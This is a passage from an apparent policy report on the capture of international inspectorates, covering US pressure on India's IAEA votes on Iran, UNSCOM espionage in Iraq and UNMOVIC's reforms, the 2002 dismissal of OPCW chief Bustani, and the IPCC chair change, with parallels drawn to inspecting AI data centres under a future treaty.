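The Board found Iran in non-compliance on September 24 by a vote of 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, as reported in The Sunday Times (Sri Lanka)'s *IAEA*. India voted in favour, although the Government of India's *Explanation of Vote on Draft Resolution on the Iran Nuclear Issue* (2005) called the finding "not justified". India said it supported the resolution because it left the matter with the IAEA for the time being and allowed more time for diplomacy.

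The next vote was on reporting Iran to the Security Council. In January 2006 the American ambassador, David Mulford, told an Indian news agency that if India did not support the resolution, the effect in Congress would be "devastating" and the nuclear deal would die there. Dawn's *India pressed to vote against Iran* (2006) carried his remarks and India's reply, which rejected any link between the vote and the deal. According to the Ministry of External Affairs' *Alleged Remarks by US Ambassador* (2006), an answer to parliament, India's foreign secretary summoned Mulford, who expressed regret and said the press had taken him out of context. On February 4 India voted with the majority to report Iran.

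Congress then passed the *Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act of 2006*, which authorised the deal and made it American policy to secure India's "full and active participation" in efforts to isolate and, if necessary, sanction Iran. The Senate had wanted to make India's participation a binding condition, but the final law only required the president to report on it, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-India Nuclear Cooperation* explains. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India in September 2008, after heavy American lobbying overcame the doubts of Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and others. Congress approved the trade agreement soon afterwards.

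Stephen Rademaker, who handled arms control at the US State Department until the end of 2006, told an audience in Delhi in February 2007, "I am the first person to admit that the votes were coerced." Varadarajan reported the remark in the Indian newspaper The Hindu (*So now we know for sure…*, 2007). Mulford called the statements attributed to Rademaker inaccurate. The newspaper replied that its journalist had been in the room taking detailed notes (Varadarajan, *Americans disown Rademaker*, 2007).

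The record shows that American officials told India its vote would affect the deal. Mulford presented this as a forecast about Congress, and it may have been accurate, but a forecast can put as much pressure on a government as a threat. It is much harder to prove that India would otherwise have voted differently. Singh (2006), in *Statement regarding India's vote on the Iran Nuclear Issue*, told parliament that Iran's secret technology came from India's "own neighbourhood", a clear reference to Pakistan, and that India could not ignore the danger. He also noted that India had voted the same way in February as Russia, China, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Ghana, Singapore, Sri Lanka and Yemen, none of which was waiting for Congress to approve a nuclear deal.

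The September vote is better evidence of pressure. India had just called the central finding unjustified, so abstaining, as Brazil and South Africa did, would have been consistent with its view. Indian commentators disagreed at the time about why India voted as it did. Kumaraswamy (2007), in *Nuclear Iran*, described a widespread belief that the votes reflected India's new friendship with Washington, while *India and the Iranian Nuclear Standoff* found that most strategic analysts saw them as a principled stand against the spread of nuclear weapons.

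Both resolutions would have passed without India's vote, by 21 to 1 and 26 to 3. India's votes gave the United States the support of a founder of the Non-Aligned Movement, which made it harder for Iran to present the dispute as a conflict between the West and the rest of the world. The pressure also concerned a political decision by governments, and nobody has shown that it altered an inspector's report.

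The Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for India comes closer to bending a rule for a powerful member's friend. Pakistan, also outside the NPT, wanted similar treatment and did not get it. There was a good reason to treat the two differently, since a Pakistani network had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The group also waived its rule for India by consensus. But the exemption was discouraging for countries that had given up nuclear weapons to gain access to technology, because India got the access and kept its weapons.

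### Replies to the complaint

A country without nuclear weapons has good reason to want inspectors in its neighbours' plants. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secret nuclear programmes, set up a joint inspectorate in 1991 and later joined the NPT. Inspections can also help a government reassure nuclear suppliers. The UAE Mission to the UN (2025) endorsed the Non-Aligned Movement's statement and, in the same speech, called the Additional Protocol "indispensable". More than 140 states have brought the Protocol into force, although Argentina and Brazil have refused it.

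Nearly every country has joined the NPT, most without being threatened. Their consent was not entirely free, since refusing could cut them off from the main nuclear suppliers. Still, a government that only wanted reactors could have left once it had built them, but only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

Developing countries hold roughly half the seats on the IAEA's Board, and they do not vote as a bloc. Argentina, Ecuador, Ghana, Peru and Singapore supported the September 2005 resolution on Iran, while Venezuela opposed it. Burkina Faso voted against the June 2025 resolution, and Niger voted against the one in November 2025. Some of these governments may have been responding to American, Russian or Chinese pressure, but others had their own views of Iran.

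### The same demands over AI

The G77 and China have already raised AI at the IAEA. At the March 2026 Board meeting, the Indian and Saudi ambassadors delivered statements on the group's behalf asking for "equitable access" to AI for nuclear safety and security, and for consultations on how the agency itself uses AI.

Outside the IAEA, developing countries' first complaint about AI is that they are excluded. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) reports that 118 countries take no part in existing international AI governance initiatives. It also cites a UN estimate that American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organizations use for AI work, while more than 150 countries have no such centres. The international network of AI safety institutes that the United States launched in 2024 had ten founding members,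 with only Kenya from Africa and none from Latin America.

American export policy has strengthened the comparison with nuclear clubs. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that let 18 close allies buy advanced AI chips freely and capped sales to most other countries, including India, Brazil and nearly all of Africa. No international body had approved the rule, and the countries it capped had no vote on it. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply.

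Under an AI treaty modelled on the NPT, countries without the most advanced models would accept limits and inspections in return for access to AI's benefits. The nuclear record gives developing countries reason to distrust this offer, because the limits would bind them at once, while access and restraint by the leading states would depend on those states' later goodwill. Nehru's argument about energy also applies, since a country with few doctors or engineers may need AI more than a rich country does but would have little say over how strict the limits were.

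The comparison has an important weakness, however, because an AI inspectorate would have far more to inspect in the United States and China, which hold most of the world's compute, than in Africa or Latin America. Inspections would burden developing countries disproportionately only if the leading AI states exempted themselves, as the five nuclear powers did. The fairest test of a proposed AI agency may therefore be whether its controls also apply to the strongest states, as India proposed in 1960.

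So far, developing-country governments have spoken more about access than about inspections. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that governance must also mean access for everyone, especially the countries that most lack compute, skilled people, data and money. In April, at a summit in Kigali, dozens of African governments and the African Union endorsed a declaration proposing a $60 billion AI fund for the continent. At the BRICS summit in Brazil that July, the leaders of Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and newer members called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries.

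Some scholars think these countries have more power than they use. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), who have worked with the ILINA Program, an AI research group in Nairobi, argue in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that India, Singapore and coalitions of developing countries could do much to govern catastrophic AI risks. One of their reasons is that such coalitions have influenced earlier international rules.

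### A seat at the UN, without much power

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that partly meet the demand for a say in AI governance. The 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assess evidence on the technology's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual two-day meeting open to all governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for July 2026 in Geneva, and the second is due in May 2027.

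Neither body can inspect a data centre or bind a government, and the Dialogue does not negotiate treaties. They are therefore unattractive targets for capture, but a majority of members also cannot use them to obtain compute. Camelli and de Mooij point out that the UN gave the Dialogue no new money from its regular budget, so it relies on voluntary contributions and existing staff. Developing countries have complained for decades that the IAEA's technical aid also relies on voluntary contributions. Camelli and de Mooij also warn that small states may end up negotiating with technology companies as well as with other governments.

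The United States opposed even this modest arrangement. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. In September, 128 of 194 speakers at the Assembly mentioned AI, up from five speakers four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That week the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

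### Disagreements among developing countries

Developing countries agree much more on access to AI than on who should have authority over it. Brazil has favoured binding rules, and its Senate passed a broad AI bill in December 2024. India's government decided in 2025 that it did not need a separate AI law for the time being. China courts both countries and the rest of the developing world as partners against technological exclusion. African governments have put more effort into raising money for data centres and training than into designing an inspectorate.

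Some governments are also getting access through Washington. In November 2025 the United States authorised large sales of advanced chips to state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In January 2026 the Emirates joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing the supply of chips and other inputs to AI. India joined in February, while hosting an AI summit in Delhi that it said was on behalf of the Global South. These governments have less to gain from a UN scheme for sharing compute than countries with no data centres, and they would risk more by voting against the United States on the board of an AI agency. Washington could press them by delaying a chip licence, much as it used the nuclear deal to press India in 2005.

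## The UN weapons inspectors in Iraq: an inspectorate used for espionage

In the 1990s, US intelligence agencies used UN weapons inspections in Iraq for espionage. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with its nuclear programme. UNSCOM's inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Iraq at any time, and no foreign intelligence service had comparable access. By early 1999, American officials had admitted keeping information gathered through UNSCOM for their own purposes.

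### Why UNSCOM relied on governments

Many Council members and inspectors expected UNSCOM to finish within about a year, so nobody designed it to last. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a history by its successor, UNMOVIC, describes how UNSCOM began without a formal budget and relied on donations and frozen Iraqi assets. It had no regular income until 1996, when it began to receive 0.8% of the money from Iraq's UN-supervised oil sales. Governments seconded and paid nearly all its staff, both at headquarters in New York and on the inspection teams. They also lent helicopters and laboratories and supplied satellite images, already interpreted. The United States provided a U-2 spy plane, painted in UN colours.

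The arrangement gave UNSCOM access to scarce expertise. Very few people have produced chemical or biological weapons in bulk, most of them worked for a handful of governments, and in the early years those governments sent their best. But UNSCOM had no intelligence section of its own, according to TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999), so several countries supplied people from their own intelligence services, including a senior KGB officer from Russia.

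In 1991, UNSCOM's American team leaders reported their findings directly to Washington. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who was UNSCOM's first head, objected and stopped the practice. From 1993 his deputy was an American, Charles Duelfer, who later told a United Nations interviewer that he could offer Ekéus "an easy connection" to parts of the US government. Ekéus needed one because much of his equipment came from the US government.

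### How help turned into use

Iraq hid weapons, destroyed others in secret and kept few records that inspectors could check. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, defected to Jordan and explained how the concealment worked. The same units hid the weapons and guarded Saddam, so anyone who eavesdropped on them to find weapons would also learn about his movements and protection.

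Scott Ritter, a former US Marine officer on UNSCOM's staff, obtained equipment from Israel to intercept Iraqi communications, and Ekéus approved its use in 1996. UNSCOM could not decode or translate what it recorded, so it sent the material to Britain, Israel and the United States. By September 1996 Ekéus was complaining to the director of the CIA that UNSCOM had been "denied access to the data", according to a memo quoted in *Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role* (Gellman, 1999). In early 1997 he told members of the Security Council that the search for weapons might also produce information useful for tracking Saddam.

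In March 1998 the United States took over the interception and installed its own equipment. According to a Washington Post report reprinted in Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, the United States allowed only two people at UNSCOM to see the results: Duelfer and Richard Butler, the Australian who had succeeded Ekéus. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the US National Security Agency (NSA) sent partial ones, and UNSCOM could not tell what was missing. Its officials became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit the NSA and look at the raw material. In two years UNSCOM had gone from running the interception with outside help to receiving extracts selected by the Americans.

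Ritter, who had lost his access, resigned that August. Iraq had just stopped inspections, and at the end of October it also stopped routine monitoring of its factories and laboratories. UNSCOM withdrew its staff in December, immediately before four days of American and British air strikes.

### What officials admitted, and what is still in dispute

On January 6, 1999, the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy on Saddam's security forces. The Post's sources, advisers to UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, said he had convincing evidence. Annan's spokesman said the same day that Annan had no evidence "of any kind". *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) cites sources who thought Annan's staff wanted to force Butler out, so the advisers may have had a motive beyond protecting the UN.

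Within days, however, American officials confirmed the main facts. The United States had intercepted the communications of Saddam's security forces, passed on what it considered relevant to UNSCOM's work and kept the rest. Officials called the material it kept a by-product of a legitimate search, and pointed out that UN resolutions asked governments to help UNSCOM with intelligence. They conceded to TIME that some of the material could help track Saddam's guards and identify bombing targets, though one said it had helped "only moderately". Butler denied ever approving help to a government for its own purposes.

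Ritter went further, accusing Washington of pushing Britain and Israel out of the operation to control the results. American officials said instead that Ekéus and Butler had feared for the safety of inspectors carrying the equipment. Ritter also claimed that the CIA had worked closely with UNSCOM since 1992. He had started the interceptions and knew them first-hand, but he had fallen out with the US government, which was investigating whether he had given secrets to Israel. Ekéus's memo and the partial transcripts support Ritter's complaint that Washington withheld information, but there is less evidence for his account of its motives.

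On March 2, Gellman (1999) made a more serious charge in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N*. He reported that technicians lent by the United States to run UNSCOM's remote cameras were intelligence officers. According to his sources, they had used the camera system for about three years to eavesdrop on ordinary Iraqi military communications, without UNSCOM's knowledge and with no benefit to its search. One official explained that "we did not want to rely on a multinational body". Officials had reportedly weighed the risk of discrediting arms control and accepted it.

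This account rests on unnamed officials and on documents the newspaper did not publish. A week after calling charges of espionage "unfathomable", the State Department would neither confirm nor deny them. Ekéus did not believe the story, because Iraqi technicians had regularly taken the equipment apart and would have noticed anything odd. In 2002 he was more critical of Washington, telling a Swedish interviewer that the Americans had placed two people in UNSCOM as experts and had wanted to know where Saddam was, which was outside the mandate. He thought they had achieved little. Iraq circulated its own version of the interview at the UN with a covering letter (Aldouri, 2002, *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq*), but The Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors* also reported his accusation, which he made against other powers too.

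The admitted facts alone come close to capture. From 1998 at the latest, an inspectorate that belonged to the whole UN was giving one member information for purposes outside its mandate, and it could not check how much. Washington gained access, but nobody has shown that it changed UNSCOM's conclusions about Iraq's weapons, so the case differs from an inspectorate that bends its findings to suit a powerful member.

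### The damage, and what UNSCOM had achieved

Iraq had called the inspectors American spies for years, and most Western governments had treated this as an excuse for obstruction. The accusation was partly an excuse, but by then it was also partly true. When the press reports appeared, Iraq had already blocked the inspections and the bombing had made their return unlikely. The reports made it much harder to argue for sending UNSCOM back.

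The Council was already divided between the United States and Britain, which wanted Iraq fully disarmed before the UN lifted sanctions, and Russia, France and China, which wanted to lift them and rely on monitoring. Russia called for abolishing UNSCOM, and Butler announced in February that he would leave in June. Inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002, and Iraq resumed work on banned missiles while they were gone.

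UNSCOM had nevertheless done most of its job. A UN panel chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim reviewed its record (Amorim (1999), in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*). UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of the 819 banned missiles Iraq had imported. It had supervised or certified the elimination of more than 88,000 chemical munitions, over 600 tonnes of chemical agents and about 4,000 tonnes of their ingredients. It had also uncovered a biological weapons programme that Iraq concealed until 1995, and destroyed its main factory. The panel concluded that "the bulk" of the banned programmes was gone.

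Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM or the IAEA, as Springer notes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, so the panel was partly reviewing its own members' work. But its conclusion held up. After the 2003 invasion, an American investigation led by Duelfer found that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks and abandoned its nuclear programme after the Gulf War.

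Intelligence from governments had contributed to this success. One government's information about Iraq's imports of growth media, the nutrients used to culture bacteria, helped force Iraq to disclose its biological programme. If UNSCOM had refused all such help, it would have been harder to misuse, but it might have missed the biological weapons.

### UNMOVIC's new rules

In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). France, Russia and China abstained. Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA until 1997, became head of the new commission. UNMOVIC followed many of the Amorim panel's recommendations on staff, equipment and intelligence.

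| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Seconded and paid by governments | UN employees on fixed-term contracts |
| Inspectors | Chosen mainly for expertise, trained on the job | Trained in advance, from a roster covering more than 50 countries |
| Equipment | Mostly lent by governments | Mostly bought by UNMOVIC |
| Satellite images | Almost all from governments | Bought from companies, with some from governments |
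| Analysis of samples | Outside teams | Its own screening laboratory, then at least two outside laboratories |
| Intelligence | Shared in both directions | Governments gave information and received none |

The one-way rule on intelligence was the most direct response to the scandal. Governments could send tips to Blix or to a single office under him. That office could ask them to clarify a point, but it could not tell them in return what inspectors had found. UNMOVIC accepts that this "may have discouraged" some governments from sharing intelligence, since they wanted to know whether their information was good, but it is impossible to know how much they held back.

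UNMOVIC did not break completely with UNSCOM. About a third of its experienced staff came from UNSCOM, and it accepted free flights by an American U-2 and French Mirage aircraft. Wider recruitment also gave other governments a chance to exert influence. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, reported that some Council members were pressing Blix to keep experienced inspectors out to placate Iraq, and that he was resisting.

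### Whether the rules worked in 2002–03

UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites between November 27, 2002 and March 18, 2003. The American and British governments said publicly that Iraq had banned weapons, and they and others told the inspectors where to look. The inspectors followed up these leads, including claims about underground plants and mobile laboratories for making germ weapons, and found no such weapons. The claims about mobile laboratories came partly from an Iraqi defector known as Curveball, whose story was false. A tip led the inspectors to a store of documents in a scientist's home, but Blix said in Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix* that they never found another.

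Blix declined to say whether Iraq had banned weapons. He explained that a great deal was unaccounted for, which meant only that it might exist. He did find against Iraq where the evidence was clear. When his experts concluded that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres, he ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles, and it scrapped dozens before the war began. An inspectorate that was merely trying to frustrate Washington would have had little reason to give that order.

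This is good evidence of independence, but the new rules do not fully explain it. The IAEA still used experts paid by governments, yet it rejected the forged documents on uranium from Niger that March. Blix's experience and reputation probably mattered too, and less than four months is a short test of the rules. Saddam still accused the inspectors of intelligence work in January 2003, but the charge carried less weight than it had against UNSCOM. The United States and Britain invaded on March 20 regardless. The Council closed UNMOVIC in 2007. There was talk of a permanent UN inspectorate to preserve its skills, but none was created, according to The Herald.

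### The same problem in a data centre

An inspector checking whether a company has trained a forbidden AI model would need to know how many chips a data centre has and how its customers use them. Those facts are commercial secrets. Some of the customers may be armed forces or intelligence agencies, and the building may hold the weights of a leading model, the numbers that let anyone with enough hardware run a copy. As with Saddam's guards, the evidence the inspectorate needs is mixed with information that other governments badly want.

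The United States would want to know what inspectors saw in China. But because most of the world's compute is in the United States, inspectors would see far more there, and China would gain more than anyone from having its own people on the teams. Each government would therefore have a reason to place staff in the inspectorate and to refuse entry to the other's staff. Iraq accepted UNSCOM under threat after losing a war, but the United States and China could refuse inspections, and either could cite the espionage in UNSCOM as its reason.

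UNMOVIC's rules would reduce the danger but not remove it. An engineer on a UN contract may return to a ministry or an AI company after a few years, and will remember what the rival's data centre looked like. The one-way rule would be hard to keep if the agency relied on American intelligence to find hidden data centres, as the IAEA relies on governments to find hidden nuclear sites. The rule also covers only what inspectors hand over, so it would not protect against a government that bugs their offices.

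Equipment may be the hardest part. The most damaging charge against UNSCOM concerned cameras that one member's technicians had installed and maintained, and Iraq's access to them did not settle the question. China would suspect monitoring devices that American companies built for an AI agency, even if they were harmless, and the United States would suspect Chinese ones. Both governments could examine the designs and take apart randomly chosen devices. The designers could also restrict the devices to reporting whether a data centre had stayed within an agreed limit. That would reveal much less, but it would leave inspectors with little evidence to work with if they suspected a violation that the designers had not foreseen.

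## The chemical weapons agency: the removal of its director-general in 2002

A government that dislikes how an inspectorate works can try to replace the person who runs it. The United States did this in 2002 at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose inspectors check that countries destroy their chemical weapons and do not make new ones. It urged the member states to dismiss the director-general, José Bustani of Brazil, and they did so eleven months into his second term, though he had been re-elected unopposed. A tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, which leaves less room than usual to argue about whether the organization broke its own rules.

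The OPCW had 145 members at the time. Each member has one vote in the Conference of the States Parties, and 41 of them sit on the Executive Council. The Conference appoints the director-general for a four-year term on the Council's recommendation, and can renew the term once. The founding treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, forbids the director-general from taking instructions from any government.

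### From a request to Brazil to a vote

Bustani had led the OPCW since 1997. The members renewed his term in May 2000, a year early and with American support. In May 2001 the US representative publicly thanked him for his "tireless work". In January 2002 the United States asked Brazil to recall him. An American official told Brugger that Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea took part in these early approaches (*Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*, 2002). Brazil answered that it was satisfied with Bustani and had no say in his future.

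American diplomats then asked Bustani himself to resign, and he refused. John Bolton, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, went to The Hague to press him. In a 2013 New York Times story, which the Star-Advertiser reprinted as *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*, Bustani said Bolton gave him 24 hours to resign. Bolton said he had offered "a gracious and dignified exit".

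In March the United States put a no-confidence motion to the Executive Council. The Council could not dismiss Bustani, but passing the motion could have made it very hard for him to stay. The motion failed. The United States then got a third of the members to support calling a special session of the full Conference, the first in the agency's history. On April 22 the Conference dismissed him with immediate effect.

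The two bodies counted abstentions differently, and that decided the outcome.

| | Executive Council, March 2002 | Conference, April 22, 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| For | 17 | 48 |
| Against | 5 | 7 |
| Abstaining | 18 | 43 |
| Votes needed | Two-thirds of all 41 members (28) | Two-thirds of the votes for and against (37) |
| Result | Failed | Passed |
| Result under the other body's rule | Passed | Failed |

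An abstention had the effect of a vote for Bustani in the Council, but it worked against him in the Conference. He had explained this to the governments outside the Council in a letter of April 2, which appears in the OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002), so many of those that abstained probably knew the effect. The motion would have failed if 18 of the 43 abstaining members had voted against it. The OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002) lists France, South Africa, Argentina and most of the Arab states among those that abstained. Only Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia voted to keep him. A third of the members removed the head of the organization, under the same kind of counting rule that the IAEA's Board uses.

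More than a dozen of the governments present could not vote because they were too far behind on their dues. Several others reportedly paid just in time. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002), Brazilian newspapers alleged that the United States had paid some of these governments' dues in return for their votes, which the State Department denied.

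### The threat over dues

The United States owed 22% of the agency's budget, or about €12 million for 2002, and had paid half. On March 18 its representative, Donald Mahley, met the Americans on the OPCW's staff. According to informal notes by Mills (2002), *Summary of Meeting Between Ambassador Don Mahley and U.S. Staff Members*, Mahley told them that all American money would stop if Bustani stayed, and that Washington was prepared to "bring the Organization down". The notes are one person's record, but diplomats gave the press a similar account. Some of the money depended on coming votes in Congress, so Mahley could present part of the threat as a prediction of what Congress would do, as the American ambassador to India did over the nuclear deal four years later.

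The OPCW could not risk finding out whether the threat was a bluff. It was already short of money and expected to carry out only 55% of its planned inspections that year. Its financial rules also barred it from spending dues that arrived after the end of the year, which it had to return to the members as surplus. In 2001 it spent €56 million of the €59.6 million it was due. Under these rules, a large contributor could cut inspections just by paying late, and later get some of the money back.

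In his *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), Bustani pointed out that the unpaid American balance was only six million euros and asked, "Is the OPCW's independence this cheap?" The other members could certainly have found that sum. But they also had to think about 2003 and later years, and about Japan, which diplomats said might withhold its dues as well. The United States and Japan together paid almost half the budget.

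It is hard to know how many votes the threat changed. According to Mills's notes, the European Union's position was that Bustani had to go for the good of the organization, because the United States would not back down. A government could take that view without believing any of the charges against him. Britain co-sponsored the motion, and a minister gave parliament a different reason, that Bustani had lost the confidence of a significant number of Council members (Hansard 2002). This reason is partly circular, since the American campaign had probably helped cause the loss of confidence. According to *US Unilateralism*, by the British MP Lynne Jones, India spoke up for Bustani and abstained in March, then voted to dismiss him in April.

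### Mismanagement or Iraq

The US government said Bustani had run the agency badly. It drew up some thirty complaints, including a budget deficit in 2000, low morale, disdain for the Executive Council and threats of punitive inspections against five governments that had criticised him. A US official told Brugger that the last straw was an attempt to get rid of his deputy, the Australian John Gee. The charge of mismanagement had some independent support. Trevor Findlay, who headed VERTIC, a London research group on arms verification, called the American campaign "ham fisted" but thought the OPCW's management and transparency needed a lot of improvement.

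Bustani disputed the complaints. He said that auditors had never reported mismanagement, and that the agency's chief financial and administrative officers had all been Americans nominated by the US government. He attributed the deficit to a country that had put off destroying weapons and so did not owe the inspection fees expected in the budget. He blamed the cut in inspections on late payers and on the United States, which had insisted on a low budget. He also offered to let an independent body investigate him, but the United States turned this down. An investigation would have taken time, but a government with good evidence of mismanagement had little other reason to refuse one.

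Bustani believed the real reason for his removal was Iraq. By his account, Iraq and Libya had indicated in late 2001 that they wanted to join the convention, and his inspectors were planning a visit to Iraq for January 2002. His experts told him that Iraq's chemical weapons no longer existed, as the American search after the invasion confirmed. Inspections might therefore have undermined the case for war.

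The best evidence that Bustani's Iraq initiative led to his removal comes from the American side. Avis Bohlen, a career diplomat who had been Bolton's deputy, told the Associated Press in 2005, in a story carried by the Sun Journal, that the initiative "made Bolton decide he had to go". An American paper from March 2002 also listed Iraq among the complaints. Bolton has always denied the connection, and in 2013 he said that Bustani "made that argument after we invaded". That is wrong, because a State Department official was already ridiculing the argument to Reuters in March 2002, a year before the invasion.

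The United States had a reasonable objection to Bustani's plan. The Security Council had assigned inspections in Iraq to UNMOVIC, whose inspectors could go anywhere, and Iraq might have used membership of the convention to argue for the OPCW's more limited inspections instead. Bohlen and Ralph Earle, another American arms-control official, thought recruiting new members was part of Bustani's job but that he should have consulted the United States first.

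The two explanations, Bustani's management and Iraq, are compatible. Earle and others were unhappy with how he ran the agency, and Bohlen said that the idea of removing him did not start with Bolton. But poor management hardly explains the hurry to remove him, or the willingness to wreck the agency in the process. Iraq probably turned long-standing irritation with him into a campaign to force him out.

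Bustani also made a more serious accusation, telling *Le Monde* that Bolton had wanted the agency to overlook some inspection results in the United States and to hire certain Americans. If this is true, Washington tried to change the inspectors' findings, which would be a plain attempt at capture. But the accusation rests on Bustani's word, and he said he refused.

Bustani was less firm towards the end. On April 5, the day he sent every member government a defence of his independence, he privately offered to replace his deputy with an American "freely chosen by the United States". In *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, Mahley (2002) read the offer to the delegates and said that Washington had rejected it. The offer was embarrassing for Bustani, and it shows that a threat of dismissal can extract concessions even from an agency head who has publicly staked his reputation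 on resisting pressure.

### The tribunal's judgment

Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that its director-general was not a staff member and that his removal was a political decision, so the tribunal had no power to review it. The tribunal rejected both arguments in *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered on July 16, 2003.

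The judges found that the members had convened the special session correctly but had given "extremely vague" reasons for the dismissal. They called the independence of international civil servants "an essential guarantee" for the organizations as well as for the officials. A fixed term would not protect the head of an organization if the members could end it whenever they liked. The judges accepted that grave misconduct might exceptionally justify early dismissal, but only after the accused had been able to present a defence to an independent and impartial body. Bustani had answered the charges in writing and in speeches, but only the governments that voted on his dismissal had judged them.

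The ruling could make it almost impossible to remove an incompetent agency head before the end of the term unless the head was also guilty of misconduct. Member governments have a legitimate interest in avoiding that, and the day after the vote, *Statement by Ambassador Donald A. Mahley* (2002) reminded them that the convention sets up "a hierarchical relationship" among the agency's organs. A law-journal *Casenote* on the judgment also points out that being an employee is only one part of an agency head's dual position.

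The tribunal set the dismissal aside and awarded Bustani the salary he would have earned up to May 2005, less what the OPCW had already paid him for the loss of his job. It also awarded him €5,000 in costs and €50,000 for moral injury; he had asked for €1 million for moral injury and had promised to give those damages to the agency's aid programme for developing countries. The OPCW paid the award, so all its members shared the cost of a dismissal that one of them had demanded.

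The judges did not restore him to office because he had not asked them to. Reinstatement would have been awkward anyway, because Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina had been director-general for almost a year, on a term that ran to July 2006. The judgment came nearly fifteen months after the dismissal and four months after the invasion of Iraq, so if Washington's aim had been to keep the OPCW out of Iraq before the war, the ruling was too late to affect it. A tribunal would have to be able to suspend a dismissal within days to make much difference to a government that is acting quickly.

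The judges wrote that the Conference "felt bound" to act at the "insistent request" of the United States. An organization that breaks its own rules because its largest contributor insists has met an important part of the test for capture, and more clearly than the IMF has in any single loan. But showing lasting capture would require evidence that Pfirter or his successors were lenient with the United States. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States quickly welcomed his appointment, but that is not enough. If the dismissal only made later directors more cautious, there would be little evidence of it.

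### A change of chair at the climate panel

Three days before the vote on Bustani, governments meeting in Geneva replaced the chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for them. Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist at the World Bank, had held the post for about five years and was willing to stay. The choice of chair drew a diplomatic effort even though the panel cannot inspect or bind anybody.

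Lewis reported for the news site SciDev.Net that in early 2001 the oil company ExxonMobil had sent the White House a memo asking whether Watson could "be replaced now at the request of the US". The environmental group NRDC published the memo with a release titled *Confidential Papers Show Exxon Hand in White House Move* (2002). Like Olney's letter about the railroad commission, the memo shows only what an interested party wanted.

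The United States did not renominate Watson. When nominations were due in March 2002, the only nominee was Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, according to Giles (2002). The United States endorsed him on April 2, noting that he would be the first chair from a developing country (U.S. Department of State, *NOAA Scientist Nominated to Climate Change Post*, 2002). European governments and most other industrialised countries then nominated Watson. Pachauri won the secret ballot by 76 votes to 49, with 7 for a third candidate (IPCC, *Draft Report of the Nineteenth Session*, 2003).

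*Watson Dumped from Climate Panel* (Physics Today, 2002) reports three reasons delegates gave for the American choice: it pleased India, it looked like support for developing countries, and a panel without an American chair would carry less weight in American politics. Linking the first reason to India's change of vote on Bustani that same month would be speculation, since only the timing connects them.

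The United States had only one vote in Geneva, and many developing countries had their own reasons to want Pachauri. Washington also did not get a chair who doubted climate change, since Pachauri supported the Kyoto Protocol, the emissions treaty that the Bush administration had rejected. This was ordinary influence rather than capture. But the panel's rules did not help. Delegates complained that the election procedure was unclear, and more than three years later they were still considering a draft of new rules, the IPCC's *Revised Draft Rules and Procedures (ROP) for the Election* (2005).

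Refusing to renominate someone is much easier than dismissing them. The United States had to make accusations, win a two-thirds vote and risk a lawsuit to remove Bustani, but it could drop Watson by withholding its support when his term ran out. It did not have to give a reason, and Watson had no breach of contract to take to a tribunal. The method works best where one state can block a candidate alone, as the United States could with Boutros-Ghali but not with ElBaradei. A government can also delay a new appointment. Third World Network recounts that American opposition in 2020 kept Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala from becoming head of the World Trade Organization until after that year's presidential election.

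A single non-renewable term would ease the pressure on a UN Secretary-General, but it could also make dismissal more tempting. Bustani was already in the last term the convention allowed him. He had no reappointment to lose, so a government that wanted him gone before 2005 had to force him out.

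## The UN in New York: visas, premises and eavesdropping by the host country

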